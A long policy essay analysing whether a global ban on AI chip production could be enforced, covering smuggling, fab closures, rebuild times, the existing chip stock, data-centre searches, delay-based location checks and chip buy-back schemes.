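Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic about controls on hardware. It argues that people usually get round controls by exploiting gaps between national rules, and that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It compares chip smuggling with the spyware trade, which brokers and resellers have reportedly helped expand despite export controls and bans. In both cases, however, producers can keep making the product. The comparison gives good reason to expect brokers to settle in countries that stay out of a ban, but it does not show that they would have much to sell.

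### Would a non-proliferation treaty for chips leak?

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met international safety standards. He expects little leakage, partly because the supply chain is concentrated. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

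He also doubts that any producer would supply a "compute haven", a country that let AI developers escape regulation as a tax haven lets companies escape tax, because it would endanger the producers' security and undercut their own companies. He argues that hoarding chips would not help for long, because each generation soon falls behind the next.

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that most assessments found diversion under the existing export controls to be "relatively small and insignificant". This was reasonable given the early evidence. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* had also described the trade as limited, though it warned that much more might follow. Later estimates contradict him, at least for China. CNAS concluded in June 2025 that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine American controls significantly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about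 a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

Smuggled chips still make up a small share of world capacity, about 3 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the big American cloud companies. Such relative measures are a reasonable way to judge an export control meant to preserve an American lead, but a poor way to judge a halt to AI development, because, as Scher and colleagues argue, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

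Belfield's proposal includes a global registry and a chain of custody, which export controls lack, so the smuggling record doesn't refute the whole proposal. But he thought the safety agency at the centre of the scheme would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Chinese buyers, the smugglers' largest group of customers, would then remain outside the scheme, and dealers could keep selling to them openly. The MIRI agreement would deal with this problem much better because China would help lead it.

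His point about hoarding is also weaker under a full ban. Old chips lose their value quickly because companies keep making better ones. If production stopped, a hoarded H100 would still wear out, but newer chips would not make it obsolete. The MIRI team's expectation that non-members' chips will become obsolete is weaker for the same reason.

### What can a higher price do?

A ban would make AI chips scarcer, which would make smuggling them more profitable. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that banning a good usually works like a heavy tax on it, and that people will smuggle chips as long as doing so is hugely profitable. Sanctions on Russian oil, for example, have not stopped everyone from buying it.

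Tighter controls seem to encourage smuggling by making it more rewarding. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase in smuggling between 2024 and 2025 to this effect. When the United States lifted its restriction on the H20, demand for black-market chips appeared to fall, at least at first.

The price of smuggled chips could rise much further under a full ban. A Chinese company that finds them too expensive can usually rent computing power abroad. A worldwide ban would make renting harder and leave smugglers with no lawful competitors. But it might reduce demand, since buyers would risk punishment for using the chips.

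A higher price affects each of the three sources of black-market chips (diverted new sales, the existing stock and secret production) differently. Under export controls, it can lead smugglers to divert a larger share of new sales and manufacturers to make more chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) describes how a shortage of American chips also pushes China to develop its own. Scarcity can therefore eventually create new supply where production is lawful.

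Under a full ban, smugglers would have no new sales to divert, whatever the price. A higher price could raise the share of existing chips that reaches the black market, but it could not increase the total number of those chips.

Suppose a million chips exist when production stops. If smugglers take 1 percent of the remaining stock each year, they get 10,000 in the first year. If a much higher price raises the rate to 10 percent, they get 100,000. Even if no chips broke down, smugglers would have taken about 650,000 after ten years at that rate, and they could never take more than the original million. Smugglers under export controls face no such limit because fabs replace the chips that smugglers divert.

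A full ban could leave smugglers well supplied for some years if the stock of existing chips were large and badly guarded. Smugglers get around oil sanctions year after year because the wells keep pumping. If every well closed, they could still sell the oil in storage, perhaps at a very high price, until it ran out.

The essay allows for this by making an exception for a policy that stops "all trade". Its author also conceded, after a discussion with readers, that export controls on chips probably do matter. Readers had argued, among other things, that oil has no counterpart to ASML, the Dutch company that makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

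The author himself added that chips aren't interchangeable the way barrels of oil are, because a buyer can't really verify that a chip is secure after buying it. On a black market full of undercover officers, buyers would worry about this more than they do now, and some of those willing to pay the most would be deterred.

The remaining source is secret production, the only one of the three through which a high price could still add new chips to the world's supply. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that stopping the production of new AI chips would be "simple". If it proved difficult, a higher price would reward anyone who kept a fab running.

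## Could AI chip production be stopped everywhere?

Very few companies can make AI chips, which is the main reason to think governments could stop production. Several production steps depend on one or two suppliers, so closing a handful of plants would halt the rest of the chain. The harder problems are what to do about phones, whose processors come from the same fabs, and what happens if China, which has its own fabs, refuses to join a ban.

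### How companies make an AI chip

Chip production starts with a design. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in each part of the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) finds that Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI chips. Its main competitor is AMD. Three companies sell 74 percent of the software used to design chips.

A fab then uses light to print the design onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns require ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Each machine costs about $200 million, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. ASML gets its optics from the German company Zeiss, and PauseAI thinks that probably nobody else could make them.

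Taiwan, where TSMC has its main fabs, makes 92 percent of the most advanced processors. TSMC has a smaller share of the whole contract chipmaking market, which includes many older and simpler chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 5.9 percent and the Chinese company SMIC at 5.4 percent. Intel also has advanced fabs but uses them mostly for its own products. Intel and Samsung are closer to TSMC in technology than in sales. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both brought "2-nanometre" chips, the newest generation, to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did.

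An AI chip also has to move a lot of data in and out of memory quickly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market and Samsung had 33 percent (SamMobile, 2026, citing Counterpoint Research), which leaves about 17 percent for Micron. The last difficult step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC does about 90 percent of it.

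Fabs also need materials. Five firms supply 90 percent of silicon wafers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names the Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO as major wafer suppliers and lists a few other firms that supply photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on a wafer) and high-purity gases. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips.

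Controls on these materials would work only if they physically kept them from a fab, because a high price would hardly matter. Akimitsu shows why with a standard result from economics:

**percentage rise in product cost ≈ input's share of cost × percentage rise in input's price**

If an input makes up 1 percent of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in the input's price makes the chip cost only 9 percent more to make. The owner of an illegal fab could therefore pay smugglers many times the normal price for photoresist and still make a profit.

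### What could a secret plant do without?

| Step | Main suppliers | Could a secret plant do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, about 86 percent of AI chips | It could adapt a stolen design |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100 percent | Yes, if it made older kinds of chip and accepted more defects |
| Advanced fab | Taiwan, 92 percent; also Samsung and Intel | No, but an older fab might be enough |
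| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Only by making weaker chips |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90 percent | Only for chips that don't use HBM |

Design would be the easiest step, because someone can copy the design files. Engineers would still have to rework them for a different fab, since each design is specific to one fab's process.

A secret plant could also make AI chips without EUV machines. SMIC can't buy them, but it makes 7-nanometre AI chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, though PauseAI reports that a large share of these chips are defective. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 without EUV, and OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s to train GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. Destroying every EUV machine would therefore end production of the best AI chips, but plants could still make chips good enough to train a model like GPT-4.

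Memory and packaging would be harder to replace. A hidden fab that could make processors would need to get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a second hidden plant or a stockpile from before the ban. It could use ordinary memory instead, as gaming cards do, but its chips would be worse at training large models.

Making frontier AI chips would also be hard to hide. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine which parts of an international AI agreement would become unenforceable first. They conclude that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. A covert fab would become more feasible if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on fewer or weaker chips, which a smaller and cruder fab could make. Even so, they expect such a fab to be easier to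 find than a hidden data centre capable of the same violation. They also recommend tracking chipmaking machines along with the chips.

That seems right for a new fab. A government that already had a fab for other chips could more easily add a secret production line, and satellite images would show only the permitted factory.

### Closing the plants

*Introducing Plan A* argues that it would be easy to control the supply of new chips. As Alexander's essay points out, all the important chip designers and factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them, so the two governments could tell the companies what to do. His argument is about licensing sales, but a government with that much control over a company's sales could probably also order it to close.

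Koopmanschap and Barten regard halting production as the fallback if tracking new chips fails. They think a halt is feasible because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and suppliers of EUV machines. But they assess only whether it is technically possible, and don't consider legal, commercial or sovereignty disputes. Those disputes could be severe, since TSMC alone took in about $40 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

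Inspectors would have several ways to check that a plant had closed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring. It also suggests that governments watch for new fabs being built. A working fab runs day and night and uses a great deal of electricity, so a sharp drop in power use would be good evidence that it had stopped. PauseAI says that ASML's EUV machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan.

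Under the MIRI agreement, the coalition would monitor any AI chip plant that was closing or switching to another product until the change was satisfactorily completed. Ending the monitoring then might be too soon if the machines were still in the building, because an idle fab is much cheaper to restart than a demolished one is to replace.

### How long would it take to rebuild?

In the July 2026 discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter proposed dismantling the whole chip supply chain, down to the equipment for building EUV machines, and dispersing the people who knew how to run it. The commenter estimated that rebuilding the supply chain and training cutting-edge models again would take 10 to 20 years, even if the deal collapsed and everyone raced to resume.

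The commenter gave no calculation for this figure. It is close to the "decade or more" that Scher and colleagues suggest, but two similar guesses are weak evidence. The history of EUV gives some independent support. ASML delivered its first prototype machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the technology in volume production until about 2019, even though ASML had experienced suppliers throughout and started from a long period of basic research.

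A second attempt would be faster in some ways. Engineers would know that EUV works, and they would have patents, papers and probably some surviving machines to study. Geology would not stop them, since Akimitsu finds that chip mineral supply is concentrated mostly because of where companies have built refineries, and governments can pay for new ones. If AI systems were still running, they could help recover lost methods.

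But written records might not be enough. Advocates of dismantling the chain argue that no single employee at TSMC knows how to make its chips, and that only the team as a whole does. This would help explain why China has struggled to copy TSMC despite determined industrial espionage. After ten years, many of the engineers would have retired or forgotten the details, and their replacements would have had nowhere to practise.

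Rebuilding the most advanced production after thorough destruction could therefore plausibly take ten years. Twenty years seems possible but less likely if rich governments treated rebuilding as an emergency. A country that wanted only chips like the A100 could get them sooner, because it would not need EUV. Leaving any working fabs open to make other products would shorten the delay further.

In a reply in the same discussion on the AI Futures Project post, a commenter who appears to be one of the plan's creators worried that a secret project with old chips would matter more if nobody else had many.

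### Phones come from the same fabs

The commenter and the person who replied had very different ideas of how much a ban would shut down. The commenter expected dismantling to have no huge effects outside the AI industry, while the person who replied imagined a world where "people have learned to live without computers".

TSMC's production shows why it is hard to shut down only AI chip production. TrendForce reports that demand for AI chips kept TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, while orders for new iPhones also raised its sales. Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* attributes the growth of TSMC's 3-nanometre production in late 2025 to phones and PCs, and links demand for its 4-nanometre process to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A fab can make different designs with the same machines, so one that makes phone chips already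 has most of what it needs to make AI chips.

A government could let fabs stay open and have inspectors check what they make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors and cameras inside fabs, interviews with staff and audits of inventory. But as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does and how powerful it is. Inspectors would have to see the designs, which are among chip companies' most valuable secrets.

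Governments could restrict memory and packaging more easily. Phones and ordinary laptops don't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so governments could ban it and close the packaging lines that attach it without taking phones off the market. That would stop production of nearly all the chips that large data centres now use for training. Some scientific supercomputers and network equipment would also lose their supply, but this would be much less disruptive than closing TSMC.

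However, a narrow ban would be easy to reverse. The companies that make HBM are also the largest makers of ordinary computer memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 87 percent of that market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. They would keep their factories and most of their engineers, as would TSMC and ASML. If the agreement failed, AI chip production might resume within a year or two, and the 10-to-20-year delay would not apply.

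A broader ban would be more durable but harder on consumers. Governments could stop all chip production that needs EUV and let phone makers go back to the 7-nanometre chips of about 2018. This fits Krueger's view that people would hardly miss a decade of progress in hardware. However, the fabs that made those phone chips could also make the A100, so inspectors would still have to look inside them. To prevent this, governments would have to limit production to even older chips, which would make modern phones and laptops noticeably worse. Cars would be affected less, since most of their chips are made with older processes, though driver-assistance computers often use newer ones.

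### AI chips have many uses

Some critics object more generally to controlling AI chips the way governments control uranium. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can track the fuel without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips, however, have many legitimate uses, and no known technique would identify only the dangerous uses while keeping everyone else's work private. On this view, strict control of the chips would give whoever ran it great power over the people who depend on them.

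This objection applies more strongly to a monitored regime than to a full ban. If people are allowed to use AI chips, inspectors have to know something about how the chips are used. Under a full ban, nobody would make new chips for any purpose, so inspectors would not need to distinguish good uses from bad. They would have to inspect factories and perhaps look for illegal sales, but they would not need to see a hospital's data, for example.

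But a full ban would end all those legitimate uses as the old chips wore out. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that Plan A's rules would raise the price of chips by perhaps a few percent, which is trivial by comparison. Hospitals, weather services and armed forces would have good reasons to ask for exemptions. Any exemption large enough to need new chips would keep a fab open and restore the lawful orders that smugglers know how to exploit.

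### What if China refused?

China could keep producing AI chips alone, though at a lower level, but most countries could not. The Institute for Security and Technology's comparison of Chinese output with H200 imports implies that Chinese fabs would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. That would still be a large supply for a black market, similar in scale to what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025.

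Chinese companies are also replacing foreign chips at home. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate the country's AI server market, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect domestic chips to take 90 percent of it. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean many more chips, since American and Chinese restrictions have both kept Nvidia out. But Huawei plans to release its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, and to upgrade its chips every year through 2029, according to Ma (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *China's chip push gains momentum*.

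Memory is the main limit on China's production of AI chips. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, although Huawei ships its own without naming the source. If some of it comes from abroad, a ban in South Korea and the United States would reduce China's output once stockpiles ran out. This limit may not last, because CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, increased its share of the world market from 4 to 10 percent in a year, and HBM is made by stacking the same basic kind of memory. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC would also need parts and servicing for its foreign DUV lithography machines, which other countries could refuse to provide.

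If every country except China stopped making AI chips, global production would fall steeply. It might fall again as parts and memory ran short, but it would not end. As the only remaining producer, China would have a strong incentive to expand its output.

South Korea would be the next most important country to include. Samsung makes both 2-nanometre processors and HBM, so it covers more of the supply chain than any other company. It depends on ASML for new EUV machines, but it could keep using its existing ones for as long as it could maintain them. South Korea is much less likely than China to refuse, because it is allied with the United States.

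### Gaming cards as a substitute

Even if every country stopped making data-centre AI chips, companies would probably still sell gaming cards. Smugglers already handle them, according to the EarthMade indictment and traders' accounts of the RTX 5090. The 5090 uses neither HBM nor the packaging that goes with it, so a ban aimed at the production of those two things would leave it on sale.

Gaming cards are a poor substitute for data-centre chips in large training runs. They have less memory and slower connections to one another, so they sit idle more often while data is transferred. But a buyer can put thousands of them in one warehouse, which avoids some of the trouble of linking computers in different places. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis and call for further research on whether people could use them to break an agreement. This is a serious gap when assessing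 a full ban, because gaming cards could become the easiest source of new computing power.

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that delays and limited memory make many small chips far less useful than their combined speed suggests. The largest successful training run on widely separated computers was only about 0.1 percent the size of a frontier run, and it used proper AI chips. Alexander concludes that even the Chinese government could not secretly gather so many phones and laptops.

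This argument is convincing for frontier models, but a ban might forbid much smaller runs. Suppose a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI agreement's ceiling. Scaled down proportionally, a run at that ceiling would need 0.05 to 0.1 percent of the world's phones and computers. That is still millions of devices, and using them would be very conspicuous. However, this estimate assumes devices of average computing power, and most are phones and cheap laptops. Anyone trying to break the ban would choose the most powerful gaming cards and need far fewer.

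Plan A proposes that governments act if production of consumer hardware heads towards twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s on present trends. They could then cap production and let companies trade permits, or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Governments might need to act sooner under a full ban, because AI companies would have nothing better to buy than gaming cards. Those companies have little use for gaming cards under Plan A, which leaves AI chips on sale.

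Redesigning gaming cards so that they can't train AI would be difficult. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, but it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners had software that defeated it on most of the others. Training AI uses much the same arithmetic as the image-sharpening features that gamers pay for, so a limit strict enough to prevent training might also spoil the cards for games. Governments could instead ban the most powerful gaming cards, which would leave gamers with weaker ones.

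## How many AI chips already exist, and could they all be found?

If every fab stopped making AI chips today, the world would still have the equivalent of about 50 million H100s. Governments could find most of these chips quickly, because a few large companies own them and keep them in very large buildings. The rest would be much harder to find, and even 1 percent of the stock is equivalent to half a million H100s.

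### How big is the stock?

Nobody seems to have published a total for December 2026, so the figure of 50 million is an extrapolation. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay from Epoch AI, estimates that chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were already running. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026.

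Quarterly sales give nearly the same answer. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 percent of the total, so the main companies together shipped about 4.5 million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, companies would add about 33 million H100e during 2026, for a total of 53 million. This is a weak check because all these figures probably rest on Epoch AI's sales data.

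The estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the five largest designers and does not subtract retired chips, though Epoch AI argues that retirements matter little while sales grow so fast. The number of physical chips also differs from the number of H100e. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e (Epoch AI's *AI chips*).

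### Who holds the chips?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Everyone else had the remaining 24 percent or so, about 5 million H100e. This group includes xAI, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and many owners that Epoch AI does not identify.

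Some of the best-known AI developers rent most of their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both own very little of that hardware. Inspectors looking for these chips would therefore deal mainly with a few cloud companies.

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. These two countries would lead the MIRI coalition, so more than four-fifths of that capacity would already be on its leaders' territory. China's share by location is about twice the share that Chinese companies own. This may be partly because the location estimate uses customs records, and Chinese customs seems to record many smuggled servers as ordinary imports.

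Outside researchers know much less about which buildings the chips are in. The public dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that Epoch's map of large data centres still accounts for a minority of the chip stock. The owners know where their chips are, and a government could make them disclose the locations.

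### Why the date of a ban matters

At the recent rate of growth, postponing a ban by one year would leave governments with 2.6 times as much computing power to find. The stock would pass 200 million H100e around the middle of 2028. Plan A assumes about that many at the start of 2029, which implies that growth slows somewhat.

Rapid growth helps inspectors because it means most chips are new. When a stock grows 2.6-fold a year, about 62 percent of it is less than a year old and 85 percent is less than two years old, so sales records for recent years would cover nearly all of it. If governments began registering each new chip at the fab two years before a ban, they would have to trace only the remaining 15 percent through older paperwork, though that could still be 30 million H100e out of 200 million. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments begin tracking chips now, without waiting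 for an agreement.

### Large data centres

Under the MIRI plan, each government would search its own territory, and the others would then check that it had not missed or hidden any chips. The search methods work less well against governments that deliberately hide chips than against careless or dishonest owners.

The search would start with owners declaring their clusters and authorities collecting several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, server builders such as Dell and Supermicro, and distributors. The authorities would then compare the declarations with the sales records. A company that had bought 5,000 chips but declared 4,000 would have to explain the difference.

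Electricity use would expose most large undeclared sites. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. A site with 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 14 megawatts, as much as 11,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues note that satellites can detect the substations and transmission lines that supply such a site, as well as its waste heat. An owner could try to disguise the site as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so they suggest sending inspectors to every smelter, since the two look completely different inside.

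Large sites also employ many people. Authorities could interview the engineers, builders and air-conditioning technicians, any of whom might know about an undeclared building.

The plan sets deadlines according to how quickly a cluster could break the agreement. The times below assume that the chips run at full speed:

| Size of cluster | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|
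| 100,000 H100e | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls around when the cluster could finish a prohibited training run. This schedule is more realistic for small clusters than the draft treaty's 120-day limit.

Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most chips early, even though registering most clusters would take much longer. They base this on a Pareto distribution, in which a few huge clusters hold most of the chips, fitted to data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Their broad conclusion is probably right, because the ownership figures also show a very concentrated industry. But the dataset misses most of the world's capacity, and small private clusters attract less publicity than large ones,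 so small clusters could easily hold more chips than the fitted distribution implies.

### Server rooms and warehouses

A room with 100 H100s needs about 140 kilowatts, and one with 16 needs about 22. Neither load would stand out in an office building or a factory. Sales records are also less helpful at this scale. According to IAPS, Nvidia's chips reach many buyers through a few big distributors, which sell to a network of small resellers around the world. Authorities might have to trace 50 chips through several companies, some of which no longer exist.

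Chips stored in a warehouse would be even harder to find, because they use no power and need no special cooling. Hiding 50,000 H100e, or 0.1 percent of today's stock, would mean hiding 20,000 chips if each were equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, like Google's latest. In eight-chip servers, with one server to a pallet, they would fill 2,500 pallets. An ordinary commercial warehouse could hold them all, and a satellite image would show nothing unusual.

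Much larger stores already exist. In *Where Are the Chips Now?*, Crawford (2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. An H200 performs arithmetic as fast as an H100, so this stockpile is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, which would be more than 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Reporters learned about it without satellites or power records, but its owners had much less reason to keep it secret than they would under a ban.

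Scher and colleagues rate each method for clusters of different sizes. The first two columns of the table below simplify their ratings for domestic searches. The last column covers warehouses, which they do not rate, so its entries are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Data centre above 10,000 H100e | Server room of 16 to 100 H100e | Warehouse of unpowered chips |
|---|---|---|---|
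| Compulsory declaration | Strong | Strong | Depends on the owner's honesty |
| Sales records | Strong | Some help | Show who should have the chips |
| Satellite images | Strong | None | None |
| Electricity use | Some help | None | None |
| Inspection | Strong | Strong to moderate | Strong once inspectors have an address |
| Interviews with staff | Strong | Strong to moderate | Weaker, since few people are involved |
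| Whistleblowers | Some help | Some help | Some help |
| Stings and black-market monitoring | Little or none | Strong | Strong if the owner tries to sell |
| Payment for chips | Little or none | Strong | Depends on the price |

Whistleblowers get a higher rating for checking on other countries, where inspectors have fewer sources of their own. A large warehouse would need guards, drivers and someone to pay the rent, and any of them could reveal it.

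Inspectors who reach the right building can still be fooled. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped servers to China, then set up non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. IAPS therefore recommends checking that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with the labels. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using the secret cryptographic key inside it.

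### Could chips be made to reveal where they are?

The same key makes remote location checks possible. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a challenge that only the holder of its key can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, which limits how far away the chip can be:

**greatest distance ≈ 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2**

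If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is probably no more than 500 kilometres away. A response from Guangzhou, in southern China, would take at least 26 milliseconds because the city is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow response is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because the signal may have taken an indirect route or been delayed by network traffic.

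IAPS considers such checks feasible within about a year, and developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. The firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is little for a company like Nvidia. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such software, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Its fleet-management software is opt-in.

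Smugglers can evade these checks by adding delays to hide a chip's position, using very fast private connections to make it seem closer to a server than it is, or taking over one of the trusted servers. A dense network of servers near likely smuggling routes would make evasion harder, as would a registry that ties each chip to a specific address.

Several other checks are possible. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, who assessed five kinds of check with two colleagues. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four of their criteria, which were verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks.

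That comparison is about chips in use under export controls. Delay-based checks only work on chips that are switched on and connected to a network, so a ban would need another method for chips in storage. One option is a random return request, in which an authority picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby embassy or similar office. IAPS rates this method as highly effective, but warns that an owner could put the requested serial number on a different chip. The CSET researchers reject mail-in inspections as not secure enough. Inspectors could, however, test the chip's key when it arrived, which should expose most substitutions.

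### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced AI chips. It has bipartisan support and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. At the end of October it was still a proposal, according to Tavenner. Companies could use any feasible and appropriate techniques, so the bill does not specifically require delay-based checks.

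Even if Congress passes the act, it would cover only part of what a worldwide ban needs. It applies to exports, while most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. It would also do little about chips already sold. Most of them lack the necessary firmware, so their owners would have to install an update. An honest cloud company would probably install it, but somebody with smuggled chips would not. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with important security patches to tempt some owners to accept it. They think this would work mainly on individuals, since a determined government could defeat the security of current chips.

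Location checks are much easier to add to new chips than to existing ones, but a full ban would end production of new chips. The checks could therefore help enforce a ban only if they became standard some time before it. At the growth rates above, two years would be enough to cover 85 percent of the stock, provided the requirement also applied to domestic sales.

### Buying the chips back

Governments could also pay people to come forward, as Krueger proposes. Scher and colleagues propose a milder scheme in which owners could sell their chips to the government or keep ownership and move them to a monitored building, perhaps in return for cheap electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody could repair them and use them elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think such programmes could account for a large fraction of the chips each country brings under monitoring.

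Buying the missing chips would be affordable. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, half a million H100e would cost around $16 billion, or $31 billion at double the price. The five largest American cloud companies planned to invest more than twenty times that in 2026. Buying the whole stock, as Krueger's full ban would require, could cost up to $1.6 trillion on the same basis, though newer chips cost less per unit of computing power.

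The market price is a poor guide to what a holder of smuggled chips would accept. William's customer agreed to pay $50,000 for each H100 in 2024, when factories were still making more. Under a ban, the government would have to compete with black-market buyers who could no longer get new chips. But someone selling to the government would face no risk of a sting and could be sure of payment, so they might accept less than those buyers offered.

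It would make more sense to start the reward high and reduce it on announced dates, because owners would wait if they expected it to rise. If the offer were made long before a ban, people might buy chips and hide them to sell back later. A high reward could also tempt staff to steal registered chips and hand them in, but the serial numbers would show that the chips were stolen.

Sellers would also need an amnesty, because many people with unregistered chips would have broken export, customs or tax laws to get them. No reward is likely to persuade someone who wants the chips for a forbidden project worth far more than the money.

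### What would 1 percent unaccounted for mean?

| Share unaccounted for | Today's stock, about 50 million H100e | Plan A's stock in early 2029, 200 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 percent | 500,000 | 2 million |
| 3 percent | 1.5 million | 6 million |

One percent of today's stock of AI chips is somewhat less than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total that smugglers brought into China through 2025. Three percent is almost as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. One percent of the stock in early 2029 would be more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and 3 percent would be more than Google owned then.

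A search that found 99 percent of all chips could therefore still leave a large supply for a black market. The missing chips would be much harder to find if they were scattered. Half a million H100e would be nearly impossible to miss in a single data centre, but in sets of 50 they would be spread over 10,000 rooms.

The share of chips that goes missing would probably vary between owners. Suppose the five big American companies failed to account for 0.1 percent of their chips and everyone else for 3 percent. Based on ownership shares from the end of 2025, 0.94 percent of all chips would be missing, or about 470,000 H100e today. More than nine-tenths of them would come from the smaller owners. Extra inspectors would therefore do more good among small cloud companies, universities and resellers than at Google.

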